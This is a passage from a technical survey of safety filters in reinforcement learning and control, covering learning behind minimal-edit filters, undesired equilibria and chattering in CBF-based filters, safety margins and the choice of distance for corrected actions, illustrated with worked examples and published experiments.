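Orseau and Armstrong avoided this problem in earlier work on interruptible agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that they let the probability of interruption approach 1 only in the limit, so the agent could keep learning from uninterrupted actions. This approach doesn't suit a filter that has to prevent every crash from the start of training.

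Suppose the corridor filter never misses and Q-learning records executed actions. The algorithm then gets no data on what going fast would do, so the value of fast stays at its initial setting. If that setting is 0, the robot values the corridor at 4 and takes the detour. If it is 20, the robot enters the corridor and always proposes fast, earning 4 each time.

A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each action, so its estimate for an unsafe action depends partly on what it has learned about safe ones. If reward rises with speed up to the safety limit, the network may well predict that reward keeps rising beyond it. The policy would then propose unsafe speeds even though the robot had never tried one. This is an inference from how networks generalise, not a result of Langlois and Everitt's proofs.

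Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, identify the same weakness. Q-learning behind a filter learns correct values only for safe actions, so it may prefer an unsafe action whose value it has not learned correctly. Projecting that action onto the safe set does not generally give the best safe action. They recommend searching only among safe actions, both when choosing an action and when updating the values. With the filter that never misses, this method gives the corridor a value of 4, whatever the initial value of fast. Recording proposed actions also gives the corridor a value of 4, but it gives fast and slow equal values, like the flat critics described earlier.

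*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a pattern like the one in the CBF-RL navigation task. Policies trained with a filter but without feedback about unsafe actions committed more violations after the filter was removed than policies trained without a filter.

### Policy gradients and large models

Policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Gros and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the correct gradient for a randomised policy behind a closest-action filter is

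∇J = E[∇ log π(u | x) · A(x, v)]

where u is the proposed action and v the executed one. The first factor is the change in the policy that would make u more likely. The second, the advantage, measures how much better v is than the policy's average in state x. The algorithm should therefore adjust the probability of the action it proposed, according to how well the executed action turned out. An algorithm that does this increases the return with the filter in place, so it accounts for the edits as direct reward maximisation does, although it may reach only a local optimum.

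Computing the policy update from the executed action can bias it. Suppose the filter turns every proposal in some state into "slow", for a return of 4. Changing the proposals can't change the return, so the correct gradient is zero, and updates based on the proposed actions average to zero. If the algorithm instead records "slow" each time, the updates depend on its current estimate of the average return. Every update makes "slow" more likely if that estimate is 3, and less likely if it is 5.

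Langlois and Everitt's experiments don't settle how policy gradients respond to edits. They tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a modification rule that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE earned −0.54, while Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa earned −0.46 and the evolution strategy earned 0.55. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. Their rule depends on the policy's probabilities, whereas a safety filter's edit depends on a single proposed action, so Gros and colleagues' formula does not apply to this test.

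None of these experiments involved a large language model, so applying their results to one is an inference. Developers often train such models with policy gradients, which are computed from the probability of the text that the model generated. Suppose a filter rewrites a model's command to a software tool before the tool runs it. If the training system records the original command (the proposed action) and credits it with the final reward, training favours whichever commands earn the highest reward after filtering. These could be safe commands if edits lower the reward, or unsafe commands that the filter misses or repairs without lowering the reward.

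If the training system instead records the executed action, it stores the rewritten command as though the model had produced it. A good outcome would then make the model more likely to write the safe version itself, which is closer to imitating the filter. The model might learn little about the command it originally wrote, and the update could have the bias described above. To predict the filter's effect on training, a developer therefore needs to know which version of the command the training system uses to update the model.

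## Getting stuck, oscillating and leaving a margin at the boundary

A minimal-edit filter can disrupt a task even if the controller behind it never learns. Each edit may be as small as possible, yet the robot may still stop short of its goal, shake back and forth near a limit, or come so close to the limit that a small error takes it across. Stopping short is safe, so a count of violations would not reveal it.

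### Stopping at an obstacle

Suppose a robot at position (x, y) in a plane has a controller that always proposes the velocity (−x, −y). Without a filter, the robot heads straight for the origin. Now suppose an obstacle is in the way, with its centre at (0, 2) and its top at (0, 3), and a CBF-QP filter keeps the robot outside it.

A robot that comes straight down from above slows as it nears the obstacle, like the robot at the wall. At the top of the obstacle, the controller proposes (0, −3). A safe velocity there can't have a downward component, and the closest safe velocity is (0, 0), so the filter stops the robot three units from its goal. Control engineers call a state where a system stays at rest an equilibrium, and one that the filter adds an undesired equilibrium.

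How much this matters depends on what happens to a robot slightly to one side of the top. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the proposal that points inward and keeps the part that runs along the edge. Since the proposal points straight at the goal, the robot slides in whichever direction brings it closer. Its behaviour therefore depends on how the squared distance to the goal, x² + y², changes along the edge.

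If the obstacle is a circle of radius 1, its upper edge is y = 2 + √(1 − x²), so near the top

x² + y² = 5 + 4√(1 − x²) ≈ 9 − 2x².

The top of the circle is farther from the goal than the points on either side, so a robot that is slightly off centre gets closer to the goal by sliding away from the top. Its offset doubles about every 0.35 seconds, and it slides round the circle to the goal. The equilibrium at the top is unstable, and only a robot that arrives exactly on the centre line stays there.

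If the obstacle is an ellipse with half-width 3 and half-height 1, the upper edge is y = 2 + √(1 − x²/9), and

x² + y² = 5 + 8x²/9 + 4√(1 − x²/9) ≈ 9 + 2x²/3.

Now the top is closer to the goal than the points on either side, so the equilibrium is stable and a robot that is off centre slides back to it. The distance to the goal keeps rising until x is about 2.9 in either direction, which is almost the full width of the ellipse. A robot that touches the upper edge anywhere in between ends up at the top and stays there, even with a little noise. To get round the ellipse, it would first have to move away from the goal, which the controller never commands.

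Each edit on the ellipse is the smallest safe one, but the robot never reaches its goal. Making the smallest edit at every step therefore does not guarantee that a fixed controller will complete its task. An agent trained behind the same filter could learn to propose safe sideways velocities instead.

### Why flat obstacles trap the robot

For an ellipse with half-width a and half-height 1, the squared distance to the goal near the top is about 9 + (1 − 3/a²)x². The equilibrium becomes stable when a exceeds √3, or about 1.73. At a = √3, the top of the obstacle has the same curvature as a circle centered on the goal and passing through the same point. The robot gets trapped if the top is flatter than that circle and slides off if it is more sharply curved.

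Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found this problem in a related controller. Their quadratic program finds the smallest action that satisfies a CBF condition for safety and a second condition for progress, instead of correcting a proposed action. The progress condition uses a control Lyapunov function V, which has its lowest value at the goal, and requires V to keep falling. The program can relax the progress condition, with a penalty, but never the safety condition. When the two conflict at the edge of an obstacle, the program relaxes the progress condition and the robot can stop.

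For a robot that sets its velocity directly, Reis and colleagues show that these stopping points lie where the gradients of V and h are parallel, so the direction of fastest progress runs straight into the obstacle. They also prove that such a point is stable if

H_V − cH_h is positive definite,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h, and c is the number for which ∇V = c∇h. This is the curvature comparison in general form. (It is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because it covers every direction. Only the direction along the edge decides the matter, since the CBF condition already stabilises motion toward and away from the edge.)

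In their simulation, even a circular obstacle trapped the robot. The circle had radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3), and V was 3x² + ½y², which weights sideways distance six times as heavily as vertical distance. At the top of the circle, c is 3 and the difference along the edge is 6 − 3 = 3, so the equilibrium there is stable. A robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

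Their remedy is to rotate V around the goal as the robot nears the boundary, so that the two gradients never line up. With this change, all the simulated robots reached the goal from the same starting points. But the method needs a third condition in the program. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) points out that Reis and colleagues assume, without proof, that the enlarged program always has a solution.

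### What a modified program can remove

Tan and Dimarogonas show that the original program can also stop a robot far from any obstacle. In one example, the robot drifts away from the goal unless its controller counteracts the drift. Because the program can relax the progress condition, the robot settles at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal, where p is the penalty weight on relaxing that condition. The distance is 1.4 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 100.

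They modify the program so that it starts from a nominal action u_nom that already makes enough progress. It then minimises

½‖u − u_nom‖² + ½pδ²,

subject to the same safety and progress conditions, where δ is the amount by which the program relaxes the progress condition. This brings it close to a minimal-edit filter. The guarantees require a valid V and h, a nominal controller that lowers V at the required rate, and a technical condition that keeps the resulting control continuous. Under these assumptions:

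- The robot never leaves the safe set.
- Its only equilibrium in the interior of the safe set is the goal.
- It has no equilibrium at boundary points where the action has no influence on h.
- It reaches the goal if it starts close enough to it.

On the boundary at the top of an obstacle, the action influences h, so a robot can still stop there under the modified program. With a circular obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), all but one of the simulated robots reached the goal. The other stopped at the top, (0, 6), and Tan and Dimarogonas prove that no choice of p removes this equilibrium.

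No smooth controller could send every robot to the goal in this setting. Some robots pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right. If the motion changes smoothly with the starting position, a robot from at least one starting position in between must pass on neither side and never reach the goal. With a single obstacle, the best possible result is therefore one unstable equilibrium, like the one on the circle of radius 1.

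### Where a plain CBF-QP gets stuck

Mestres and colleagues analyse the plain CBF-QP, which corrects a controller's proposals without a separate progress condition. Let f̃ be the motion that the unfiltered controller would produce. A state on the boundary is an undesired equilibrium exactly when

f̃ = δ g G⁻¹ gᵀ ∇h for some negative number δ,

where g describes how the action affects the motion and G sets the weights in the filter's measure of distance. For the robot and the obstacle, g and G are both the identity matrix, so the condition says that the controller pushes straight into the obstacle.

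The place where the robot stops doesn't depend on α or on which h is chosen for a given safe set. With a gentler filter, the robot therefore still stops at the same place by the ellipse, but takes longer to get there.

Except in borderline cases, a plane with one bounded obstacle has an odd number of undesired equilibria, with one more unstable than stable. The circle has a single unstable equilibrium. The ellipse has three, a stable one at the top and an unstable one near each end, at x ≈ ±2.9. If the safe set is bounded, the number is even and half of them are stable, so a robot can get stuck without any obstacle in its way. In one example, a robot must stay inside a disc that contains its goal, but its controller would take a roundabout route that leaves the disc. The filter stops the robot at a stable equilibrium on the disc's edge.

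Changing the controller can help. On the ellipse, suppose it proposes (−0.2x, −y) instead of (−x, −y). Without a filter, the robot still reaches the goal but moves sideways more slowly. With the filter, the quantity that falls along the edge is now 0.2x² + y², which is about 9 − 0.13x² near the top, so the equilibrium there is unstable and the robot slides round.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that automates this kind of adjustment for linear systems. The method simulates the filtered system from many starting points and penalises trajectories that stay far from the goal. It then tunes the controller, α and the weights in G together, while keeping the unfiltered controller able to reach the goal. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, this removed stable undesired equilibria while the robot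 stayed safe.

Tuning a linear controller does not always keep the system from getting stuck. For a system with a single control input, Mestres and colleagues construct an obstacle that traps some trajectories under every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter. They do not rule out a nonlinear controller that avoids the problem.

### Circling and running away

A filtered system can also get caught in a limit cycle, a closed path that it repeats indefinitely without reaching the goal. For systems in a plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that a linear α with a steep enough slope rules out limit cycles inside the safe set. Every bounded trajectory then ends at an equilibrium, which may be the goal or a point where the robot gets stuck.

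In three dimensions, the system may get stuck in a cycle whatever the choice of α. In one example, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0) and the goal is at the origin. The controller pulls the system toward the first axis six times as fast as it pulls it along that axis, and also turns it around that axis. On the far side of the ball, the filter cancels the pull but leaves the turning, so the system circles on the surface at a radius of about 0.92. This cycle exists for every α.

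Adapting the distance calculation from the ellipse to the controller's unequal pulls shows that this cycle is unstable. A system that starts on the surface slightly outside the cycle goes around the ball and reaches the goal, while one that starts slightly inside spirals in to a stable equilibrium at (3, 0, 0). Permanent circling is therefore rare, but the cycle borders a region of starting points from which the system gets stuck.

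A system that stays safe can even keep moving farther from its goal. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study a simple oscillator, like a weight on a spring, that settles at position 0 without a filter. In one of their cases, the constraint requires the speed v to be at least q/2 − 1, where q is the position. At q = 4, the speed must be at least 1, so the system has to move farther out, where the minimum speed is higher still. From any safe starting point beyond q = 2, the constraint itself forces the system to keep moving away from 0, and no controller or filter that obeys the constraint can prevent this.

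Closer to the goal, the filter can affect whether the system returns to it. Kiss and colleagues calculate which starting points lead back to the goal when the oscillator is lightly damped. If α is below 0.2955 (measured relative to the oscillator's natural frequency), these points all lie inside a closed curve around the goal, and a system that starts just outside the curve moves away from it and escapes. Above that value the closed curve disappears, although some safe starting points still don't lead to the goal. In this system the filter can only add forward acceleration, and a lower α makes it do so in more states. Lowering α may look cautious because the filter intervenes earlier, but it can make it harder for the system to return to the goal.

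Not every constraint creates this risk. If the required minimum speed stays constant or falls as q grows, Kiss and colleagues prove that the system returns to the goal from every starting point and for every positive α. Mestres and colleagues show that if the safe set has a bounded boundary, as it does around an ordinary obstacle, then for any chosen bounded region, a steep enough linear α keeps trajectories that start there from running away. But for any linear system with fewer controls than state variables, some constraint makes the system run away from certain safe starting points under every controller. For linear systems with more than two dimensions, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) relates whether undesired equilibria exist to whether a certain matrix has an odd or even number of positive real eigenvalues.

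### Chattering and longer horizons

A controller that keeps heading for the boundary can also cause chattering, even when the filter chooses the closest safe action. The filter stops each violation, but the controller's next proposed actions bring the system back to where the filter has to intervene again.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) traces the problem to the standard filter minimising only the first edit in its planned sequence, as the filter in the figure-eight experiments does. Because the size of later edits isn't penalised, the filter makes a tiny edit now instead of a moderate one, even if that makes a large correction unavoidable a moment later. The system can come very close to the boundary before the filter pushes it back hard.

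Their remedy is to count the next M edits instead of only the first:

minimise Σ 0.85ʲ ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1,

where π(xⱼ) is the action that the controller would propose j steps ahead and uⱼ is the planned safe command. The factor 0.85ʲ gives later edits less weight. To predict future proposals, the filter runs the controller on its model of the system. This works for a neural network but not for a human pilot, whom the filter cannot query in advance.

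They tested the method on a real Crazyflie drone. The controller was set to fly the drone back and forth over 1.5 m in each direction, while the filter kept it within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. They flew the drone five times with each filter, for 497 steps per flight. The table also includes a standard filter with an extra penalty on rapid changes in the command.

| Filter | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Total size of edits (m) | Largest edit (m) | Number of edits |
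|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, M = 1 | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76.0 |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81.0 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175.4 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194.2 |
| M = 1 with smoothing penalty | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299.4 |

With M = 10, the drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more than twice as often as the standard one, which makes the smallest possible edit at each step, but the total size of its edits was 31% lower.

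The smoothing penalty also reduced the shaking, but it changes safe actions too. In a simulation with a safe trajectory that changed direction quickly, the filter with the penalty pulled the system well off course, while the other filters did not intervene. The longer horizon avoids this problem but needs more computation, which in simulation made each decision take about 7% longer with M = 2 and 60% longer with M = 10. A policy trained with the filter in place may need these fixes less, because it can learn to stop proposing the actions that cause the chattering.

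Chattering is partly a safety problem. Engineers usually fit the filter's model to ordinary motion, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that rapid switching can take the system outside the conditions in which the model is accurate. The filter's guarantee may then fail while the system is near the boundary. An accurate model doesn't prevent chattering, though, since the standard filter also chattered in a simulated cart-pole task where its model was almost exact.

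### When closeness becomes a violation

The best safe policy may operate close to the boundary, as in the point-on-a-line task, so being close is not a fault in itself. A system with an exact model, instant measurements and a correct safe set could stay at the boundary forever without crossing it. Being close becomes harmful when one of these conditions fails.

A variation on the wall example shows how. Let the limit be a line on the floor, so that the robot can cross it. The robot starts 3 m away and always proposes 1 m/s toward the line, and the filter limits its speed to α times the remaining distance. Suppose first that the distance readings are 0.1 seconds old. In a separate case, the readings are current, but a slope that the model leaves out adds 0.1 m/s to the robot's motion toward the line. These figures follow from the equations of motion:

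| α (per second) | Time to come within 10 cm (s) | With old readings | With the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | Never crosses | Settles 10 cm past the line |
| 10 | 2.9 | Crosses at full speed | Settles 1 cm past the line |

At α = 10, the filter should start to brake 10 cm before the line. But the robot travels 10 cm in the time the reading takes to arrive, so it is already at the line when braking starts. At α = 1, braking starts so early that the delay hardly matters, but the robot takes 1.4 seconds longer to get within 10 cm of the line.

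The opposite happens on the slope. The robot stops only when the filter commands it to back away at 0.1 m/s, which the filter does only after the robot has crossed the line. With a low α, the robot goes farther past the line before the filter pushes back hard enough. In general, an error of e in the predicted rate of change of h can take h down to −e/α, the same bound that applied to an imperfect copy of a filter.

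Lowering α therefore leaves more room during the approach but doesn't protect against a persistent error, whereas an explicit margin does. If the filter treats a line 10 cm before the real one as the limit, the robot with α = 1 on the slope comes to rest at the real line instead of beyond it. A 5 cm margin would be enough for the robot with α = 10 and old readings. Unlike a low α, a margin makes some space permanently unusable, so a robot that has to work within 5 cm of the line can't do its job with a 10 cm margin.

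Learned approximations are harder to cover with a margin because their errors vary from state to state. A single margin has to be large enough for the largest error among the states the system will visit, so it is larger than necessary almost everywhere else. The policy also influences which states the system visits. If its reward is highest near or beyond the boundary, it is likely to reach states where the learned filter is too permissive. As with Kushwaha and Biron's margin, a margin that suits one policy may therefore be too small for another.

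### Adjusting caution to the policy's confidence

A fixed setting applies the same caution everywhere. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, instead make the filter more cautious when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation. They distinguish conditions in which the filter's assumptions hold from those in which they do not. Every setting is safe when the assumptions hold, so extra caution only reduces speed. If the assumptions fail, no setting guarantees safety, but extra clearance may prevent a crash.

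They tested this with a simulated F1TENTH car, a small racing car that steers using laser scans. The filter checks three emergency manoeuvres: braking to a stop with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right. The clearance h is how far the car would stay from the track's edge in the best of the three. At each step, the filter executes the action closest to the policy's proposal that uses up at most a fraction γ of this clearance.

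A second neural network, trained to reconstruct the policy's observations, measures confidence. When it reconstructs a scan poorly, the scan differs from what the policy saw in training, so the filter lowers γ, which ranges from 0.55 at full confidence to 0.08 at zero confidence.

The policy had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. Borquez and Fisac tested it on three harder tracks with sharper corners, including right turns, which the training tracks did not have. For each method, they ran 60 laps with the friction value used in the filter (1.05) and another 60 on a slippery surface (0.6) without giving the filter the new value.

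| Method | Crashes, expected friction | Lap time (s) | Crashes, low friction | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | none finished |
| Fixed γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Fixed γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Adjusted γ | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

With the expected friction, none of the filtered cars crashed, and the car with the permissive filter was a second per lap faster than the one with the cautious filter. On the slippery surface, the car with the permissive filter crashed on 10 laps and ran out of time on 2 more, because the filter's model was now wrong and driving that close to the edge had become dangerous. The car with the adjusted filter finished every lap under both conditions and was slightly faster than the one with the cautious filter in each.

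The benefit over a simple cautious setting is modest. Keeping γ at 0.08 also prevented every crash and made laps 1.2 seconds slower with the expected friction and 0.5 seconds slower on the slippery surface. Borquez and Fisac did not test a fixed value in between, such as 0.2, which might have been nearly as fast and just as safe.

The method also depends on low confidence coinciding with danger. The confidence measure can't detect friction. It worked here because the sharp corners, where the missing grip mattered most, were also unfamiliar to the policy. If the car hit a slippery patch on a gentle corner like those the policy had trained on, confidence would probably stay high, and the filter would let the car run close to the edge.

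## Which distance measures what the policy intended

A minimal-edit filter has to pick one action from the safe action set, whatever margin it keeps. Most filters use Euclidean distance, which sums the squared changes to each component of the action. Lin and Xu object that this measure ignores how a change affects long-term performance, so the closest safe action may be a poor substitute for the proposed one.

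The choice of distance does not affect safety if the safe action set is correct, because every distance selects an action from that set. By the optimality theorem, the choice matters less for a policy that learns behind the filter than for a frozen one, which can't adapt its proposals.

### How units change the closest action

Suppose a robot's action consists of a forward speed v, in metres per second, and a turning rate ω, in radians per second. Turning takes the robot away from an obstacle ahead, so the filter allows more speed the faster the robot turns: v − ω ≤ 1. The policy proposes 2 m/s and no turn. The table gives the closest safe action for different choices of units, with the results converted back to m/s and rad/s.

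| Units used for the distance | Executed speed (m/s) | Executed turning rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| m/s and radians/s | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| m/s and degrees/s | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| cm/s and radians/s | 2.00 | 1.00 |

All three actions are safe. The choice of units alone determines whether the robot slows down and turns a little, brakes in a straight line, or turns hard at full speed.

Engineers often divide each component by its range, which makes the distance independent of the units but dependent on the hardware. If a new motor doubled the robot's top turning rate, the same turn would take up half as much of the range and count a quarter as much in the squared distance, even though its effect on the task would be the same.

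### Weighting the edit by its cost to the task

In the earlier example, two motors share a power limit, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The policy now proposes (1, 1), and the task depends mostly on the first motor. Changing the motors by δ₁ and δ₂ causes a loss of ½(9δ₁² + δ₂²). The Euclidean edit reduces each motor by 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and a loss of 1.25.

A weighted filter minimises (v − u)ᵀW(v − u), where W is a matrix of weights. For a single linear constraint aᵀv ≤ b, the derivation works as it did for Euclidean distance, except that the edit now points along W⁻¹a:

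v = u − [max(0, aᵀu − b) / (aᵀW⁻¹a)] W⁻¹a

With weights of 9 and 1, W⁻¹a is (1/9, 1) and aᵀW⁻¹a is 10/9. The excess is 1, so the filter takes 0.1 off the first motor and 0.9 off the second. The executed action is (0.9, 0.1), with a loss of 0.45. This edit is longer than the smallest Euclidean edit, at 0.91 compared with 0.71, but its loss is 64% lower.

Changing units has the same effect as changing weights. Measuring the first motor's power in a unit one third the size triples the numbers and multiplies their squares by nine, which gives the weights 9 and 1. An engineer who uses plain Euclidean distance has therefore chosen weights, perhaps without considering the task.

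### Curvature-guided filters

Designers rarely know the task's loss in such a simple form. Lin and Xu estimate it from the action-value function Q(x, u), the quantity that a critic learns. They assume that the policy proposes the action with the highest value. Q is level at that point, so a small edit loses a value of about

½(v − u)ᵀW(v − u), where W = −∇²Q(x, u).

The Hessian ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the action, and it describes how sharply the value falls in each direction. The filter uses W as its weights, so it makes most of the edit in directions where the value falls slowly. The problem is still convex if the safe action set is convex, and Lin and Xu report that it takes about as long to solve as the Euclidean version.

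If Q is exactly quadratic, as in the motor example, the filter finds the best safe action. Otherwise, the value it loses compared with the best safe action is at most

L₂D³ / (3μ³).

Here L₂ limits how fast the Hessian changes between actions, and μ² is the smallest curvature of Q in the region that contains the relevant actions. D is the radius of that region in the weighted distance, so no edit is longer than D/μ in ordinary distance. The filter's choice is best for the quadratic part of Q, so any shortfall comes from the remainder. The remainder grows with the cube of the edit's length, so doubling the longest possible edit makes the bound eight times larger.

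Lin and Xu also prove that the weighted edit is at least as good as the Euclidean one when

½(ℓ_E² − ℓ_W²) ≥ L₂D³ / (3μ³),

where ℓ_E and ℓ_W are the lengths of the Euclidean and weighted edits, both in the weighted distance. The left side is the advantage that the weighted edit would have if Q were quadratic. In the motor example it is 1.25 − 0.45 = 0.8. With μ = 1 and D = 1.58, the smallest radius that covers both edits, the condition holds if L₂ is at most about 0.6.

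When the filter learns Q from data, the guarantee gets worse by G√(2ρ)D/μ², where G is the steepest slope of Q in the region and ρ is the largest error in W. This term is very conservative. For the motors, an error of 0.01 makes it about 1.06, which is more than the advantage of 0.8. But if the filter's weights were off by that much, at 8.99 and 1.01 instead of 9 and 1, the loss would rise only from 0.45 to 0.450005. A filter that fails the condition may therefore still do better than a Euclidean one.

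Lin and Xu tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that followed a reference path past a spherical obstacle. The filter corrected the four rotors' thrust and learned Q from flights by the original controller. The drone avoided the obstacle with both distances, but it stayed closer to the path and lost less value with the weighted distance. The published results are plots, without averages over repeated flights, so they show that the method can help but not how often it does. The tracking result is more convincing than the value result because the value comparison appears to use the same learned Q that set the weights.

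A harder problem is that the filter needs the curvature at the proposed action, and that action is unsafe whenever an edit is necessary. If the policy has always run behind a filter, there are no data on what happens when the system executes such an action. Training a critic on proposed actions doesn't solve this. Markgraf and colleagues showed that the critic's correct value is flat in the direction that the filter blocks, so the curvature in that direction is zero and W would not penalize edits along it.

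Lin and Xu acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate Q near the proposal. During training, they favour functions with strong curvature and small higher-order terms so that the learned Q meets the theorem's assumptions, but this can't affect whether the true Q meets them.

### Executing the safe action with the highest value

A filter can also ignore distance and execute the safe action with the highest Q-value, as Gros and colleagues recommend for Q-learning. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if Q is correct for all safe actions. A better safe policy would have to choose a safe action with a higher value in at least one state, but this rule already picks the highest. Q does not have to be correct for unsafe actions, so the method avoids the main weakness of the curvature approach.

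Searching directly for the safe action with the highest value can also find actions that no weighted distance would select. Suppose an action has one component, u, the limit is u ≤ 1, and the policy proposes 2, which has a value of 10. Executing 1 has a value of 3 because it steers the robot into a dead end, while executing 0 has a value of 8. With only one component, 1 is the closest safe action to 2 under any weighting, so every weighted distance selects it, whereas a direct search selects 0 because its value is higher.

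The search can be slow, however. Lin and Xu point out that the problem is generally nonconvex, so it may need a global search or repeated local searches at every step. With 100 settings per component, there are 10,000 combinations to check for two components and 100 million for the four rotors of a quadrotor.

The method also does not use the proposed action when choosing a replacement. This loses nothing important if Q describes what the policy was trying to achieve, but the filter will not account for any reason for the proposal that Q does not capture, such as a passenger's preference for one parking space.

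### Trusting the objective behind an unsafe proposal

Both value-based methods rely on an objective that may have favoured the unsafe action. This can be harmless if the designer deliberately left safety to the filter and the reward describes the rest of the task well. But an unsafe proposal can also be a sign that the reward or the learned value is wrong, in which case the filter would choose the replacement using the same error.

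In the motor example, suppose the designer swapped the two motors' weights, and the second motor actually matters nine times as much as the first. The weighted edit to (0.9, 0.1) then has a loss of 3.65, while the Euclidean edit's loss is still 1.25. If the weights can only be correct or swapped, the weighted edit has the lower expected loss only when the designer is more than 75% sure they are correct. Euclidean distance is a reasonable hedge here, but only because the two motors use comparable units.

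Errors in the safe action set add another risk. A filter that searches for valuable actions may mistakenly accept one that looks valuable because it is dangerous. Even a search for the closest action can be affected by these errors. In their racing study, Oh and colleagues built a filter on a learned estimate of safety. When it searched all combinations of steering, throttle and brake for the closest acceptable action, its safety record was unsatisfactory.

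They solved this by limiting the search to 2,000 actions on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback policy's action. The fallback always satisfies the constraint, and the direction toward it adds information about what is safe. The executed action is the closest acceptable one on that line, though a closer one may exist off it. A direct search for high values would probably need a similar restriction, since it is more likely to move far from the driver's action.

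### Keeping the path and changing the speed

Some policies have no reward to provide the weights. A diffusion policy, for example, learns from human demonstrations and generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, argue that a filter for such a policy should keep the robot on its intended path and only slow or stop it. Even a small edit that pushes the robot off the path can seriously disrupt the task, because it can put the robot in a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy's next actions are unreliable.

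They simulated three object-handling tasks with an obstacle moving across the table. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 91% of runs on average, with no guarantee of safety. Success fell to 4% with a CBF filter and to 69% with their path-keeping filter, which had to stop the robot before any contact. The two filters differ in more than their choice of distance, because the path-keeping filter also plans a smooth trajectory through several of the policy's actions at once. A version that handled one action at a time succeeded in 41% of runs, still far more than the CBF filter. They also withheld the robot's velocity from the policy so that slowing down would not itself create an unfamiliar situation.

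*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies the same idea to cars. Its filter keeps the planned steering and finds the smallest change in speed that satisfies a CBF condition. This is the limit of a weighted distance as the weight on steering goes to infinity. For the robot with v − ω ≤ 1, it gives 1 m/s and no turn, which is almost exactly what measuring the turn in degrees happened to give.

On driving scenarios in which the original planner always crashed, their method cut the collision rate to 10.29%. It also improved the overall driving score on two standard test sets. Part of the improvement may come from other features, since the method also models vehicle shapes more closely and feeds each correction back into the planner.

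A filter that changes only the speed can't steer around obstacles, so if a stationary vehicle blocks the planned path, the car waits until the planner proposes another path. Stopping may not prevent a collision, because another vehicle can still drive into the car. Ku and Lyu prove that some safe speed always exists because a stopped car can't reduce its own clearance, but their formula counts only the car's own motion.

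### One step or a whole trajectory

A filter that minimises the edit at each step does not necessarily minimise the total edit. For this reason, Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, calls the standard CBF-QP filter "myopically optimal" and constructs filters that are optimal over an infinite horizon but more conservative.

Suppose a car has to be 1 m/s slower by the tenth step from now. A filter that checks only the current step may change nothing for nine steps and then remove the full 1 m/s, for a total squared edit of 1. Removing 0.1 m/s at every step gives a total squared edit of 0.1. The unsquared edits add up to 1 in both cases, so spreading them out is better only if one large edit is worse than ten small ones. That is plausible for a passenger, and it agrees with the drone experiments described earlier, in which a longer horizon led to more edits but much less shaking.

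The filter in the drone experiments had to predict the policy's future proposals, but Gros and colleagues describe a version that doesn't. It minimizes the squared distance between its first action and the policy's proposal, plus the task's predicted cost over the next several steps, so it needs a model of the system and a task cost. Because the added cost counts even when the proposal is safe, the filter may change safe proposals too. This makes it partly a planner, so the objection about trusting the objective also applies to it.

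### Learning a filter that blocks less

The distance matters only when the filter intervenes, so a designer can also preserve more of the policy's behaviour by making the filter accept more actions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does this with Dyna-SAuR, which learns the filter and the task policy together, using a model of the system that also estimates its own uncertainty.

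In each state, a filter network outputs a vector that defines a flat boundary through the space of actions. The filter accepts actions on one side and replaces any other action with the closest accepted one, by Euclidean distance. The vector's direction sets the direction of the boundary, and its size, between 0 and 1, sets how much the filter blocks. If the action is a single number between −1 and 1, a vector of size 0.1 blocks 10% of the range and one of size 0.9 blocks 90%.

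The filter network trains only in the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system avoids failure states and the model's uncertainty is low enough, and a large penalty otherwise. Training also subtracts an amount proportional to the size of the filter's output, which favours filters that block less. As the policy collects more data, the model's uncertainty falls in more situations and the filter can block less.

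Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart-pole that had to reach a distant goal and on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten training runs each. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods. On the cart-pole, it failed at most once per run and had the highest return of the safe methods. On the walker, its return was similar to the best alternative's. A method with no safety mechanism had higher returns on both tasks.

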